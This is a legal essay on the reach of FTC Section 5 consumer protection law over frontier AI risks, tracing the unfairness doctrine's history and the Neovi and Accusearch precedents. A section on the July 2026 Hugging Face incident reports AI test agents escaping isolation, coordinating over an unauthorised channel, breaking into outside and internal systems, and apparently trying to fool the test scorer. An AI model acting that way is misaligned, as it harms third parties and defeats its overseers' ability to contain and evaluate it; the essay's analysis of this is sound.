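# The limits of general consumer protection law for frontier AI risks

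## What consumer protection law does, and what frontier AI risks are

Consumer protection law governs how sellers treat their customers. In the United States, its broadest federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (15 U.S.C. § 45), which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Congress created the agency in 1914 to police unfair competition between businesses, and added this ban in 1938 to protect customers as well as competitors. Because the ban's wording is not specific to any industry or technology, the ban is the main existing federal law that the government could apply to AI developers.

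Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. Agents are programs that break a goal into steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or code editor. Some of the risks are ordinary consumer problems, such as a chatbot misstating a refund policy. Others have little to do with buying and selling, including harm to people who have never used an AI product and disasters that have not yet occurred. How far Section 5 can address these other risks depends on its details, starting with its two legal tests.

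### Deception

In *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, Dickinson (2025) traces the idea that sellers must not cheat to fifteenth-century English cases about undelivered wool and spoiled wine. He argues that the basic bargain, in which sellers deal honestly and buyers look after their own interests, has hardly changed since.

The modern test for deception comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. A firm deceives if something it says, leaves out or does would probably mislead a customer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually misled. In a bait and switch, for example, a shop advertises a cheap television that it does not intend to sell, so that it can steer the people who come in to a more expensive one. The advertisement would mislead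 a reasonable shopper, and the price is material because it is the reason the shopper came. Fine print may not correct a false headline. Obvious exaggeration is usually allowed, though the FTC once refused to treat "electronic miracle", a description of a television antenna, as harmless puffery.

This test is useful against AI developers. The FTC generally treats claims about safety as material, and it regards an objective claim as deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for it. A company that advertised its agent as unable to leave a test environment, without having checked, would be open to a deception claim. Florida's attorney general is already taking a similar approach under state law. According to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, the state has sued OpenAI and wants a court to stop the company from advertising ChatGPT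 as safe, accurate or reliable.

Deception law applies to what a firm conveys, and a firm can release an extremely dangerous product without conveying anything false. Suppose a developer publishes an accurate report that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems and that its safeguards sometimes fail, then releases the model. The developer has taken a large and perhaps indefensible risk, but it has misled nobody. A developer that makes no safety claims is in a similar position, with some qualifications.

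Silence can be deceptive when it leaves a reasonable customer with a false belief, and the FTC holds that offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for the purpose for which it is sold. A company that sold a coding agent that tended to delete customers' files could therefore be liable even if it had said nothing about reliability. But fitness depends on the buyer's purpose, so an agent that writes excellent code for its owner while endangering someone else's network is arguably fit for what the owner bought it to do. A company that has never offered a model to anyone has made no such implied promise. The FTC also warns that an omission is not deceptive just because consumers would have benefited from the information. As a result, a developer can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising less, even if it makes nothing safer.

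### Unfairness

Unfairness does not depend on what the firm says, so most of the serious argument about Section 5 and frontier AI concerns the ban on unfair practices rather than the ban on deceptive ones. The test for unfairness is in § 45(n), as printed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, and its wording dates from 1994. The FTC may declare a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers ...". The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its finding.

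In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC described how servicemen from the Holland Furnace company took apart people's home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the householders agreed to buy parts or services. The case predates the present wording of the unfairness standard but fits it. The householders lost money, which is the injury in most unfairness cases. They could not reasonably avoid the loss once the servicemen had taken their furnaces apart. The practice had no obvious benefit to anyone but the company, and the servicemen could have carried it out without lying.

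The 1980 letter also gives some idea of how the FTC reads each condition. Trivial and "merely speculative" harms are not "substantial", and hurt feelings ordinarily aren't either. A small harm to a great many people can be substantial, as can a significant risk of concrete harm or an unwarranted danger to health and safety. When the agency weighs benefits, it includes the burden its own remedy would place on society, such as reduced incentives to innovate. On avoidability, the FTC expects consumers to compare what is on offer and reject what is bad, so it steps in mostly when a seller has obstructed that choice.

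### How a case proceeds

An FTC case normally begins in private. The FTC investigates consumer matters mainly through civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents, written answers or testimony. A company that receives one may petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The commissioners may issue a complaint once they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law (FTC, 2025).

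The firm can then settle or contest the case. To settle, it signs a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC ordinarily accepts public comments on the agreement for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. The final order, called a consent order, binds the firm to the duties both sides agreed to.

A firm that contests an FTC complaint goes to trial before an administrative law judge, who issues an initial decision. Either side may appeal to the full commission, so the body that issued the complaint also decides the appeal. If the firm loses there, it can go to a federal court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. If the FTC wins, it gets a cease-and-desist order requiring the firm to stop the conduct.

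A firm generally owes civil penalties only after it violates a final FTC order. Each violation carries a separate penalty, and if the firm continues to disobey, each day counts as a separate violation. The statute caps the penalty at $10,000 per violation, which the FTC adjusts for inflation every year. A firm can be fined without a prior order against it if it knowingly breaks an existing FTC rule, or knowingly does what the FTC has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. Neither exception covers a novel kind of misconduct, so the first offence brings an order and only the second brings a fine. The FTC can also bypass its own tribunal and ask a federal court for an injunction against a firm that is violating the law or "is about to violate" it.

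State laws largely copy Section 5. By the mid-1970s, most states had adopted some version of a model act that the FTC promoted, according to *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025), a report by the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance. State laws often carry tougher financial penalties. The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018) found that every state except Rhode Island let its enforcement agency seek civil penalties for a first violation. The maximum ranged from $1,000 in Pennsylvania to $50,000 in Illinois if the state shows intent to defraud.

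### Who gets hurt

Frontier AI can harm people whose relationships to the developer differ widely, and it helps to sort the risks by that relationship before asking what the law can do about them.

The user is the person closest to the developer. Dickinson Wright cites a 2024 decision that held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a customer, and a 2025 ruling by a federal court in Florida that allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. Both disputes are over a product that somebody used, and they look much like older disputes over other products.

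Lawyers call it third-party harm when a product harms someone who neither bought nor used it but who can be identified afterwards. Examples include a business whose network an AI agent breaks into and a person whose face somebody else puts into a fabricated video.

Frontier AI could also damage society at large, with the harm spread so thinly that no particular person can point to a loss. If fabricated news became so common that voters stopped believing accurate reports, everyone would be worse off, but hardly anyone would have a legal claim.

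The last group is catastrophic risks, which are possible events that would cause very many deaths or very large losses and usually have a low or unknown probability. For example, a model could help someone make and release a dangerous pathogen, or a group of agents could disable a power grid. The victims would include both users and non-users. These risks differ from the other groups in their scale and in the lack of any record of past injuries to work from.

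Congress and the FTC built the law around the first group, specifically users as buyers. The word "consumers" appears in every part of the unfairness test. The legal scholar Herrine describes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* a bipartisan view, dominant among federal regulators for four decades, that the purpose of consumer protection was to promote informed choice. On that view, people protect themselves by choosing among sellers, and the government makes sure they have the information to do so. This makes sense for someone buying a furnace, but it does not protect bystanders, because they are not choosing a product.

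The FTC has itself declined to take up a society-wide question. It said in its 1980 letter that it had denied a petition for a rule requiring fuller disclosure of aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise or jurisdiction were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons.

Still, the law may cover some people other than the buyer. Section 45(n) refers to injury to consumers, and does not say that they must be the offending firm's own customers. Herrine also reports a recent shift among regulators towards goals such as protecting the vulnerable and preserving privacy.

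### The Hugging Face incident

A real case of the injured stranger occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its released products. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they got out and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dated 26 August, attributes the episode mainly to a research model for internal use only, though agents running a second model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, also took part.

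The best outside evidence on scale comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack, which began on 11 July. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

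These figures deserve some caution because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the logs, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes otherwise.

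Hugging Face bore the main harm. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on how its products work. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI came forward five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of intent matters a good deal under criminal hacking law, which generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, but less under Section 5, because the unfairness test has no element of intent.

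Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed agents posting messages and reaching the internet in late May, and that the people handling a related security problem in early July did not grasp how significant this was.

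The facts fit consumer protection law poorly in almost every respect. Nobody, including Hugging Face, had bought the research model, because OpenAI never meant to release it. No customer relied on a promise about it. A Section 5 case against OpenAI would have to rest on unfairness, and on injury to people who were not its customers in this matter.

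## How the FTC's unfairness power was narrowed by 1994

In 1994 Congress made injury to consumers a condition of every unfairness finding, so an unfairness case over the Hugging Face break-in would have to start from that injury. Between 1964 and 1980 the FTC used looser criteria and could also weigh whether a practice offended public policy or was immoral. It gave up most of this discretion after a political fight over television advertising to children.

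### The 1964 criteria

The looser criteria came from a rule on cigarettes. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General released a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The FTC proposed a rule a week later and issued it in July, requiring every pack and advertisement to warn that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". The rule never took effect, according to *Three Rules and a Constitution* (MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz). Congress asked the FTC to hold off, then passed a law that required a milder warning and barred the agency from requiring anything more on the packs.

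What lasted was the FTC's explanation of how it decides that a practice is unfair. It listed three factors:

1. whether the practice offends public policy, as found in legislation, court-made law or elsewhere;
2. whether it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous";
3. whether consumers, competitors or other businesses suffer substantial injury from it.

A practice could meet the first factor without breaking any law. It only had to come within "at least the penumbra" of some established idea of unfairness, meaning close to it without matching it exactly.

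The FTC rarely used the criteria over the next eight years, according to a 2003 paper by Howard Beales, a former director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection. That changed with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co.* (1972). The case concerned trading stamps, which shops gave to customers as a bonus and customers could exchange for gifts. Sperry & Hutchinson, the largest stamp company, sued or threatened businesses that let people swap or sell its stamps, and the FTC ordered it to stop. An appeals court threw out the order, holding that the FTC could act only against conduct that violated the letter or spirit of the antitrust laws.

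The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the FTC could protect consumers from unfair practices regardless of their effect on competition, and that the agency could consider public values "like a court of equity", a court that decides by fairness more than by fixed rules. The justices quoted the 1964 criteria in a footnote. They also noted that Congress had deliberately left the law open-ended. A Senate committee had reasoned in 1914 that if the statute listed twenty unfair practices, businesses could invent others.

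The FTC still lost because it had defended its order only on competition grounds, and the Court would not uphold the order for reasons the agency had never given. The justices therefore did not need their remarks about the criteria to decide the case. This makes the remarks weaker precedent than they sound, but the FTC took them as encouragement.

### The fight over children's advertising

By 1978 the FTC was in the middle of seventeen rulemakings, according to Herrine's *Unfairness, Reconstructed*. The one that got it into trouble, known as KidVid, concerned television advertising to children. The FTC proposed to ban all advertisements aimed at children under eight. For older children, up to about eleven, it would ban advertisements for sugary foods shown to cause tooth decay and require disclosures or counter-advertising for other sugary foods. It argued that young children do not understand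 that a commercial is trying to sell them something.

Congress had encouraged the KidVid project, and Herrine reports that the public generally liked it, but the food, toy, broadcasting and advertising industries organised against it. The Washington Post, which itself earned advertising revenue, wrote that the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) applies the phrase to an FTC proposal on the accuracy of AI chatbots. Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman at the time, had weakened his position by suggesting, according to Beales, that the agency could also use unfairness to punish tax cheats and polluters.

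Members of Congress had introduced almost 150 bills against the FTC by June 1980. Congress also let the agency's funding lapse, which closed it for several days. The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 then permanently barred the agency from using unfairness as a basis for the children's advertising rule, known as KidVid. The Act also suspended the use of unfairness in other rulemaking for a time. Herrine writes that the suspension covered all rules, while Beales writes that it covered only new rules restricting advertising. The FTC dropped KidVid in 1981 because, as MacLeod and colleagues explain, it could not conclude that a ban would achieve its purpose, or that it could stop the objectionable advertisements without suppressing many useful ones.

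### The 1980 statement and the 1994 law

Some members of Congress wanted to abolish the unfairness power. In June 1980 two senators asked the FTC whether Congress should limit its authority to false or deceptive advertising. All five commissioners, including Pertschuk, signed the reply that December. The letter, now known as the Policy Statement on Unfairness, defended the unfairness power by tying it to injury.

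The commissioners called unjustified consumer injury "the primary focus" of the law and set out the three conditions that now appear in § 45(n). They dropped immorality as a separate ground. They wrote that truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy too, and that the FTC had never relied on immorality alone.

The FTC still considered public policy, but mostly as evidence that a practice injures people. It said a policy could occasionally settle the question of injury by itself, if a legislature or court had already determined that the injury existed. Its example was a mail-order firm that sued customers in courts they could not reasonably reach, which the FTC had found unfair by analogy with the constitutional right to due process. A policy used this way had to come from a formal source, such as a statute, a judicial decision or the Constitution, and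 had to be widely shared, not "the isolated decision of a single state or a single court".

Even this exception did not last. In 1982 the FTC recommended that Congress define unfairness by statute, and explained that the definition did not need to include public policy. Congress enacted a definition in 1994, when it reauthorised the agency for the first time in fourteen years.

| | 1964 criteria | 1980 Policy Statement | 1994 statute |
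|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A factor in its own right | Usually evidence of injury, occasionally enough alone | Evidence, but never the primary basis |
| Immoral or unscrupulous conduct | A factor in its own right | No longer a separate ground | Absent |
| Substantial injury | To consumers, competitors or other businesses | To consumers; the main ground | To consumers; required in every case |
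| Whether consumers could avoid the injury | Absent | Required | Required |
| Whether benefits outweigh the injury | Absent | Required | Required |

A rule that the FTC proposed for non-prescription drugs illustrates the difference. It would have let advertisers describe these drugs only in the exact words that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels, on the theory that the labelling rules established a public policy. Beales points out that nobody had considered whether other truthful wording would hurt anyone, or might even help. In May 1981, five months after the Policy Statement, the commissioners unanimously rejected the proposal.

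### What the change means for AI

Suppose a developer releases a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Under the 1964 criteria, the FTC could have argued that the release offended the public policy behind the laws against biological weapons, even if the developer had not broken those laws. It could also have argued that risking other people's lives for profit is unscrupulous. A court might have rejected both arguments.

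Today the FTC could not win a case on either argument alone, because it would have to meet all three conditions in § 45(n). Even a correct judgment that the release endangers society would not by itself meet those conditions.

The narrower wording on injury also affects businesses. The 1964 criteria covered harm to "competitors or other businessmen", which plainly includes Hugging Face. A lawyer bringing the case now would have to argue that the word "consumers" covers the company, or rely on harm to the people who use its platform.

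The limit on relying on public policy constrains the FTC most where there is little record of past harm. In 1980 the commissioners wrote that policy becomes more important "whenever objective evidence of consumer injury is difficult to obtain". Catastrophic risks are about the clearest example of that difficulty. The FTC may still cite policy in such a case, but the less evidence of injury it has, the closer the case comes to resting primarily on policy, which Congress has forbidden.

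Public policy can still help show that a kind of harm counts as a substantial injury. In *FTC v. Kochava*, the FTC sued a data broker for selling location data that could reveal who had visited a reproductive health clinic. A federal court in Idaho accepted that an invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury, pointing to the many laws that protect sensitive information. The FTC could cite the laws against hacking as evidence that people are injured when an AI agent breaks into their accounts. It would still have to prove that the agent had done so or was likely to.

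Under the FTC's own standard, general alarm about AI would not qualify as public policy, because the commissioners ruled out policies drawn from "the general sense of the national values". An AI safety law passed by only one state would not qualify either.

### Two readings of the history

Beales argues that the narrowing corrected a misuse of power. In his account, the FTC of the 1970s could base a rule on the commissioners' personal values and ignore what it would cost consumers. The reforms required the agency to show that a practice did more harm than good, and left essentially political choices to Congress. For example, Beales does not think the FTC should be the one to ban fast food or fast cars, even though someone might argue that they do more harm than good.

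He also thinks the agency overreacted. In the 1990s it almost stopped using unfairness, and sometimes twisted deception law to cover conduct that was harmful but not really deceptive. Herrine largely agrees that unfairness fell out of use. As far as he can tell, the FTC began no rulemaking based on unfairness alone between 1993 and the Biden administration.

Accounts differ on why the FTC's unfairness power narrowed. Herrine (2021), in *The Folklore of Unfairness*, argues that businesses led the backlash against popular measures, and that the officials who took over the FTC after the 1980 statement, rather than the statement itself, shrank unfairness to its current form. Fear also played a part. As an intern at the CFPB in 2014, Herrine heard veteran officials warn against otherwise justifiable cases because of something called KidVid.

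Herrine reads the present test more broadly than those officials did. On this reading, an injury can be a setback to any interest the law already protects. The FTC may look to public policy to identify those interests, decide how much effort to expect of consumers, and weigh harms against benefits.

Neither history is entirely fair. KidVid's total ban applied only to advertising to children under eight, and the FTC relied on deception as well as unfairness, but Beales describes it as an attempt to ban all advertising to children on the grounds that it was immoral. Herrine emphasizes the later officials, but Pertschuk, who had championed KidVid, signed the Policy Statement before Ronald Reagan took office, and it already contained the view that markets are normally "self-correcting". However, when he signed it, Congress was threatening to take away the FTC's unfairness power.

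The statute's wording supports Herrine's position on consumer choice. Section 45(n) contains nothing about informed choice or self-correcting markets, so Beales's view that unfairness law exists mainly to protect choice rests on the Policy Statement, which does not bind the courts. Even in that statement, the commissioners did not expect consumers to take every possible precaution. They acknowledged that people could avoid some injuries by hiring experts to test products, but said this might be too expensive to be practical.

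Beales takes the statute to mean that public policy cannot be an "independent basis" for a finding of unfairness, but the actual phrase in the U.S. Code is "a primary basis". That is stricter, because it also rules out a case that rests mainly on policy with some supporting evidence of injury. Herrine gives policy a role at every stage of the test, so an ambitious case built on his reading could run into this limit. He replies that policy would only guide the analysis of injury, not replace it, and that he knows of no decision against an agency for relying on policy improperly. That is some reassurance, though agencies that seldom bring ambitious cases give courts few chances to reject them.

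In 2023 a federal court in Texas took a narrower view of unfairness, under wording almost identical to that of the FTC's statute. It stopped the CFPB from having its bank supervisors treat discrimination as an unfair practice, because Congress had not clearly authorised it. Herrine considers the reasoning confused, and the case was still on appeal when he wrote. But the ruling suggests that a court could require clear permission from Congress before letting the FTC use its unfairness power to regulate frontier AI.

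Even if Herrine is right about the law, the FTC would gain only limited power over catastrophic risk. He accepts that the agency must produce evidence of injury, and he thinks it should often wait for guidance from Congress when an issue goes well beyond settled policy. Beales would leave such an issue to Congress from the start. How much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for more capable AI is far from settled policy, so the FTC would lack a secure basis for deciding it under either reading.

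## Harm to people who are not customers, and to society

The FTC has won cases on behalf of people who never dealt with the company it sued. Section 45(n) requires an injury to "consumers" but does not define the word, and two federal appeals courts have applied it to such people. Both cases involved ordinary misconduct on early commercial websites, but they are useful precedents for harm that a frontier AI system might do to people who are not customers.

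### A website that printed cheques for fraudsters

The more important precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (2010). Neovi ran Qchex, a website that created cheques for users and sent them by post or email. To open an account, a user gave a name, an email address and bank account details. Qchex could not reliably check who owned the bank account, and its cheques did not need a signature, so anyone with another person's account details could draw on that person's money.

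Over six years Qchex froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 cheques worth more than $402 million, over half the value of everything drawn through the site. In 2005 the company began testing new accounts by depositing between three and twenty cents and asking the user how much had arrived. But the test did not apply to emailed cheques, and a user who passed it with one bank account could then draw on others.

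Qchex argued that its users had created the fraudulent cheques. The court replied that by this logic a publisher does not create books, because an author supplies the words. Qchex had built and controlled the system, knew the fraud rate was high, and kept printing and delivering cheques without proper verification. Its president testified that the company had expected fraud from the beginning. The court upheld a judgment made against Qchex without a trial, and an order to give up $535,358 in revenue.

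Many of the victims had no dealings with Qchex until a cheque turned up. In one example from the court record, a woman met a man online who arranged for her to receive a $4,000 Qchex cheque as a gift. He then persuaded her to wire $3,000 of it to a supposed friend in Nigeria. The cheque was worthless, so she lost the $3,000 and had to pay her bank's overdraft fees.

### A website that sold phone records

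The Tenth Circuit's *FTC v. Accusearch Inc* (2009) concerned a website, Abika.com, that sold details of other people's telephone calls. Customers paid Accusearch, which ran the site, and it forwarded their requests to outside researchers who obtained the records. With a few exceptions, federal law forbids phone companies to disclose these records without the subscriber's consent, so obtaining them almost always took fraud, theft or a breach of that law.

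The injured people were the phone companies' customers, not Accusearch's. The FTC argued that they had suffered emotional harm, sometimes from being stalked or harassed, and had often paid substantial sums to change phone companies. According to eWeek, the trial judge found that the sales had exposed people to health and safety risks, including threats from stalkers.

Accusearch argued that it had broken no law, because the ban on disclosing phone records applied only to phone companies. The appeals court held that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. The subscribers had lost a legal protection whether Accusearch or someone else had broken the phone-records law. This holding helps the FTC in AI cases, because a developer could not defend itself just by arguing that Congress has not yet banned what it did.

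The decision is weaker authority on injury, because Accusearch did not dispute that part of the FTC's case on appeal.

### Who counts as a consumer

In both cases the FTC could point to identifiable people who had suffered concrete harm, and to a service that had supplied the means of harming them. The cases do not settle how far the word "consumers" extends, because neither company based its appeal on the argument that the word excludes non-customers.

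The word "consumers" could mean people who are injured as somebody's customers, even if not the defendant's. That would explain both results, because fraudsters took money that the Qchex victims kept at their banks, and Accusearch's researchers got records that the subscribers' phone companies were supposed to keep private. The word could also mean members of the public in general, since everyone buys things. The Accusearch trial judge's concern about stalkers somewhat supports this broader meaning, because a stalker's victim suffers as a person rather than as a telephone subscriber. But the stalker would have used the victim's phone records, so the judge's finding also fits the narrower meaning.

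Whether "consumers" means only purchasers or the public as a whole could decide a case about catastrophic risks. A person who dies in an epidemic that somebody started with a model's help has not been injured in any purchase, and would count as a consumer only under the broader meaning. The choice hardly matters for fraud, since most fraud victims lose money through a bank or a shop.

The FTC can defend the broader meaning of "consumers" on the grounds that the statute does not require a purchase and that the agency's 1980 statement treats unwarranted risks to health and safety as substantial injuries. But Congress could have written "persons" and chose "consumers" instead. If the word covers everybody in every situation, it does not limit the statute at all. That objection seems serious, particularly for a court that already suspects the FTC of stretching its authority.

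### When someone else does the damage

A developer can often argue that a criminal, not the company, injured the victim. *Neovi* greatly weakens this defence. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can be liable for practices that contribute to someone else's scheme "if the injury was a predictable consequence of those actions". The company need not intend the harm or actually know about it.

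Qchex also argued that thieves already had the victims' bank details and would have harmed them anyway. The court answered that a company that helps cause an injury is not excused because someone else would have caused it. AI developers might argue similarly that a scammer could have used a rival's model or found the same information online. *Neovi* suggests this would not defeat a claim of causation.

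The Ninth Circuit held Qchex liable only for what it did itself, which was to create and deliver the cheques. The court stressed that it was not holding Qchex liable for aiding and abetting, and took no position on whether the FTC Act allows such liability. A developer whose model writes a fraudulent email on the developer's own servers is in a fairly similar position to Qchex. The comparison is weaker for a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, because it takes no part in what people do with the copies. Against that developer, the FTC would rely on older decisions, which the court cited with approval, holding that a company itself breaks the law when it gives another the means of committing a fraud.

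The larger uncertainty is how predictable the harm has to be. More than half the money drawn through Qchex came from accounts that Qchex later froze for fraud. The court also discussed a 1997 case about a company that kept bank accounts for a telemarketing scheme, in which 40% of the payment drafts came back as unauthorised. Misuse of a popular AI model would probably make up a far smaller share of its use. Its developer can still predict that some users will commit fraud, as any email provider can. If predicting some fraud were enough, almost every communications company would be causing consumer injury and could defend itself only under the other conditions in § 45(n).

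The Tenth Circuit also considered in *Accusearch* whether the company was protected by Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. The court said that nobody would ordinarily call the builder of a highway responsible when a bank robber uses it to flee. Accusearch was different because it had solicited requests for confidential records and paid researchers to get them, knowing that they used illegal methods.

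A general-purpose model falls between the highway and Qchex. Its developer moves closer to Qchex if it learns that criminals are using the model in a particular way and does little about it. The developer also has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than a message board does, because the law covers information "provided by another" and a chatbot generates much of its answer itself.

An autonomous agent makes causation easier to prove in one respect. The fraudsters who used Qchex were independent people who could be blamed for their own crimes. An agent is not a legal person, so if a company runs its own agent and the agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the company has nobody else to blame. If a customer runs the agent, the FTC can argue that the customer and the developer are both responsible, because under *Neovi* one violation may have several perpetrators.

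Harm is harder to predict with agents, because an agent may cause damage in a way its developer has never seen, whereas Qchex had received thousands of telephone calls about the same fraud. In the Hugging Face incident, the FTC would want to use evidence that, weeks earlier, an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet. A company could not safely avoid such evidence by refusing to look for it, because the Ninth Circuit objected to protecting an operator that "turned a blind eye".

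### The misled user and the defrauded stranger

Suppose a company sells a chatbot as a tax adviser, and the chatbot invents a deduction. A user who claims it and has to pay a penalty is injured as a consumer, because she bought the product and can show how much money she lost. The FTC could easily identify her as a victim, though it might have trouble with other parts of the case.

Suppose a scammer uses an AI model to imitate a young man's voice, telephones his grandmother and persuades her to send $5,000 for bail. She has never used the model and may never learn which one the scammer used. But she is an identifiable person who has lost money, much like the woman with the worthless cheque. *Neovi* fits this harm better than any other that frontier AI might cause to strangers.

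The FTC would struggle to connect her loss to a particular developer. In the Qchex case, the trial court drew on the company's own database, which held the fraudulent accounts and the bank details users had entered, to determine the size of the injury. But a recording of a cloned voice may carry no trace of the model that produced it, and if the scammer ran a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer would have no record of that use either.

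### The hacked business

When an agent enters a company's systems, the company is easy to identify and can usually calculate the cost of repairs, but it is less clear whether it counts as a consumer. The Ninth Circuit listed businesses among Qchex's victims, along with the University of Chicago, Goldman Sachs and the FTC itself. To assess the injury, it relied on the total value of the cheques from frozen accounts, without separating individuals' losses from those of organisations. This suggests that the judges saw no great difference between the two, but they did not rule on whether organisations are consumers.

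A business that buys software or cloud storage is a consumer of it in the ordinary sense, so the FTC has a reasonable argument when a supplier cheats a business customer. Hugging Face is a harder example because it was injured as the owner of computers, and the agents that broke into them were not part of anything it had bought from OpenAI. The 1964 criteria's reference to businesses was also later dropped, which weakens the argument for treating Hugging Face as a consumer.

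The FTC would have a safer case if it relied on harm to individuals rather than to the business. If an agent copies private data belonging to users of a hacked platform, those users are in much the same position as the telephone subscribers in *Accusearch*. But if the agent only disrupts the servers and the company absorbs the cost, there may be no individual victim to name.

A hacked business has other legal options. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes three that apply to AI agents in the United States: the federal computer fraud statute, a website's terms of service, and the common-law claim of trespass to another's property. The article is mainly about agents that browse websites for ordinary users, and argues that platforms have too much freedom to shut them out. The same laws are relevant to an agent that enters a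 business's systems without permission.

Contract and trespass claims each have gaps. Terms of service are of little use against an intruder that never agreed to them, and trespass requires some harm to the property. Pattison and colleagues contrast two trespass cases. In one, eBay won a court order against a company whose automated program generated about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. In the other, the court rejected Intel's claim over mass emails to its employees because the emails had not damaged or impaired its servers. Still, a large company can hire lawyers and bring these claims itself, so it needs the FTC less than a defrauded grandmother does.

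### Adding up small harms

In *Neovi*, the appeals court supported the FTC's view that small losses can count when enough people suffer them, citing a 1985 appeals court decision. If a company's shopping agent overcharges two million users by $3 each, the total loss is $6 million, even though few of them would complain. The FTC also does not need an exact count. The trial court in *Neovi* acknowledged that it could not say how many of the cheques were fraudulent, but the appeals court accepted the overall value as sufficient.

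*Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (Selbst and Barocas, 2022) applies this reasoning to products that work worse for some people than for others. For example, a voice recognition device may often misunderstand speakers from a particular community. Each of them gets a little less than they paid for and wastes some time on the failures. Selbst and Barocas argue that the FTC can treat the total injury as substantial if a large part of the population suffers the same small injury.

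The FTC can count many small losses together as one large injury, such as two million losses of $3, but only if each person has lost something that a court would recognise. The losses must also come from the practice that the FTC is challenging. If a hundred companies' models each contribute slightly to a general problem, the FTC cannot charge one company with all of it.

### Elections, security and public health

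These limits matter most for damage to society. Suppose a campaign uses a model to call voters in cloned voices and tell them the wrong election date. Investigators might find people who stayed at home as a result, but those people would have been harmed as voters rather than as customers. If the public generally lost trust in genuine recordings, there would be even fewer identifiable victims.

Similarly, a model that makes hacking cheaper may force households and businesses to spend more on protection. The FTC could in principle add up this cost, but in practice nobody could say how much of it one developer's model had caused. Once criminals use the model to empty people's accounts, the FTC can identify the victims, and the case becomes an ordinary one about intermediaries.

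One piece of false medical advice can lead to both easy and hard cases for consumer protection law. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a father that a measles vaccine is dangerous, so he does not have his daughter vaccinated, and she catches measles and infects a neighbour's baby. The father is a misled user, and his daughter's illness is a concrete harm that followed from the advice. The baby is a third party whose illness is equally concrete, but the FTC would have to prove that the daughter was the source of the infection. The town's resistance to measles also falls, but this harm has no identifiable victim.

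The FTC could still do something about the town's problem by bringing a case for the father and other users like him. An order that stopped the chatbot from giving false vaccine advice would protect their neighbours too. This works when the public harm passes through individual users who are also injured. It would not work for the election calls if the campaign that bought the service got what it wanted.

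### The case for a broader reading

*Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (Selbst and Barocas, 2023) makes the fullest case for a wide view of consumer injury. Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, and Solon Barocas, a researcher at Microsoft, developed this law review article from their 2022 paper. It is about discrimination, but much of the argument concerns people subject to AI that others have bought.

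Existing discrimination law mostly regulates whoever makes a decision, such as an employer or a lender. But when an employer buys software to rank job applicants, the software may be the source of the bias. Selbst and Barocas argue that Section 5 lets the FTC proceed against the software's maker as well. They treat the applicants as consumers who cannot reasonably avoid the injury, because the employer chose the software. This is a broader reading of "consumer" than *Neovi* or *Accusearch* required, because job applicants are trying to sell their labour and, unlike a bank's customers, have not bought a service from anyone.

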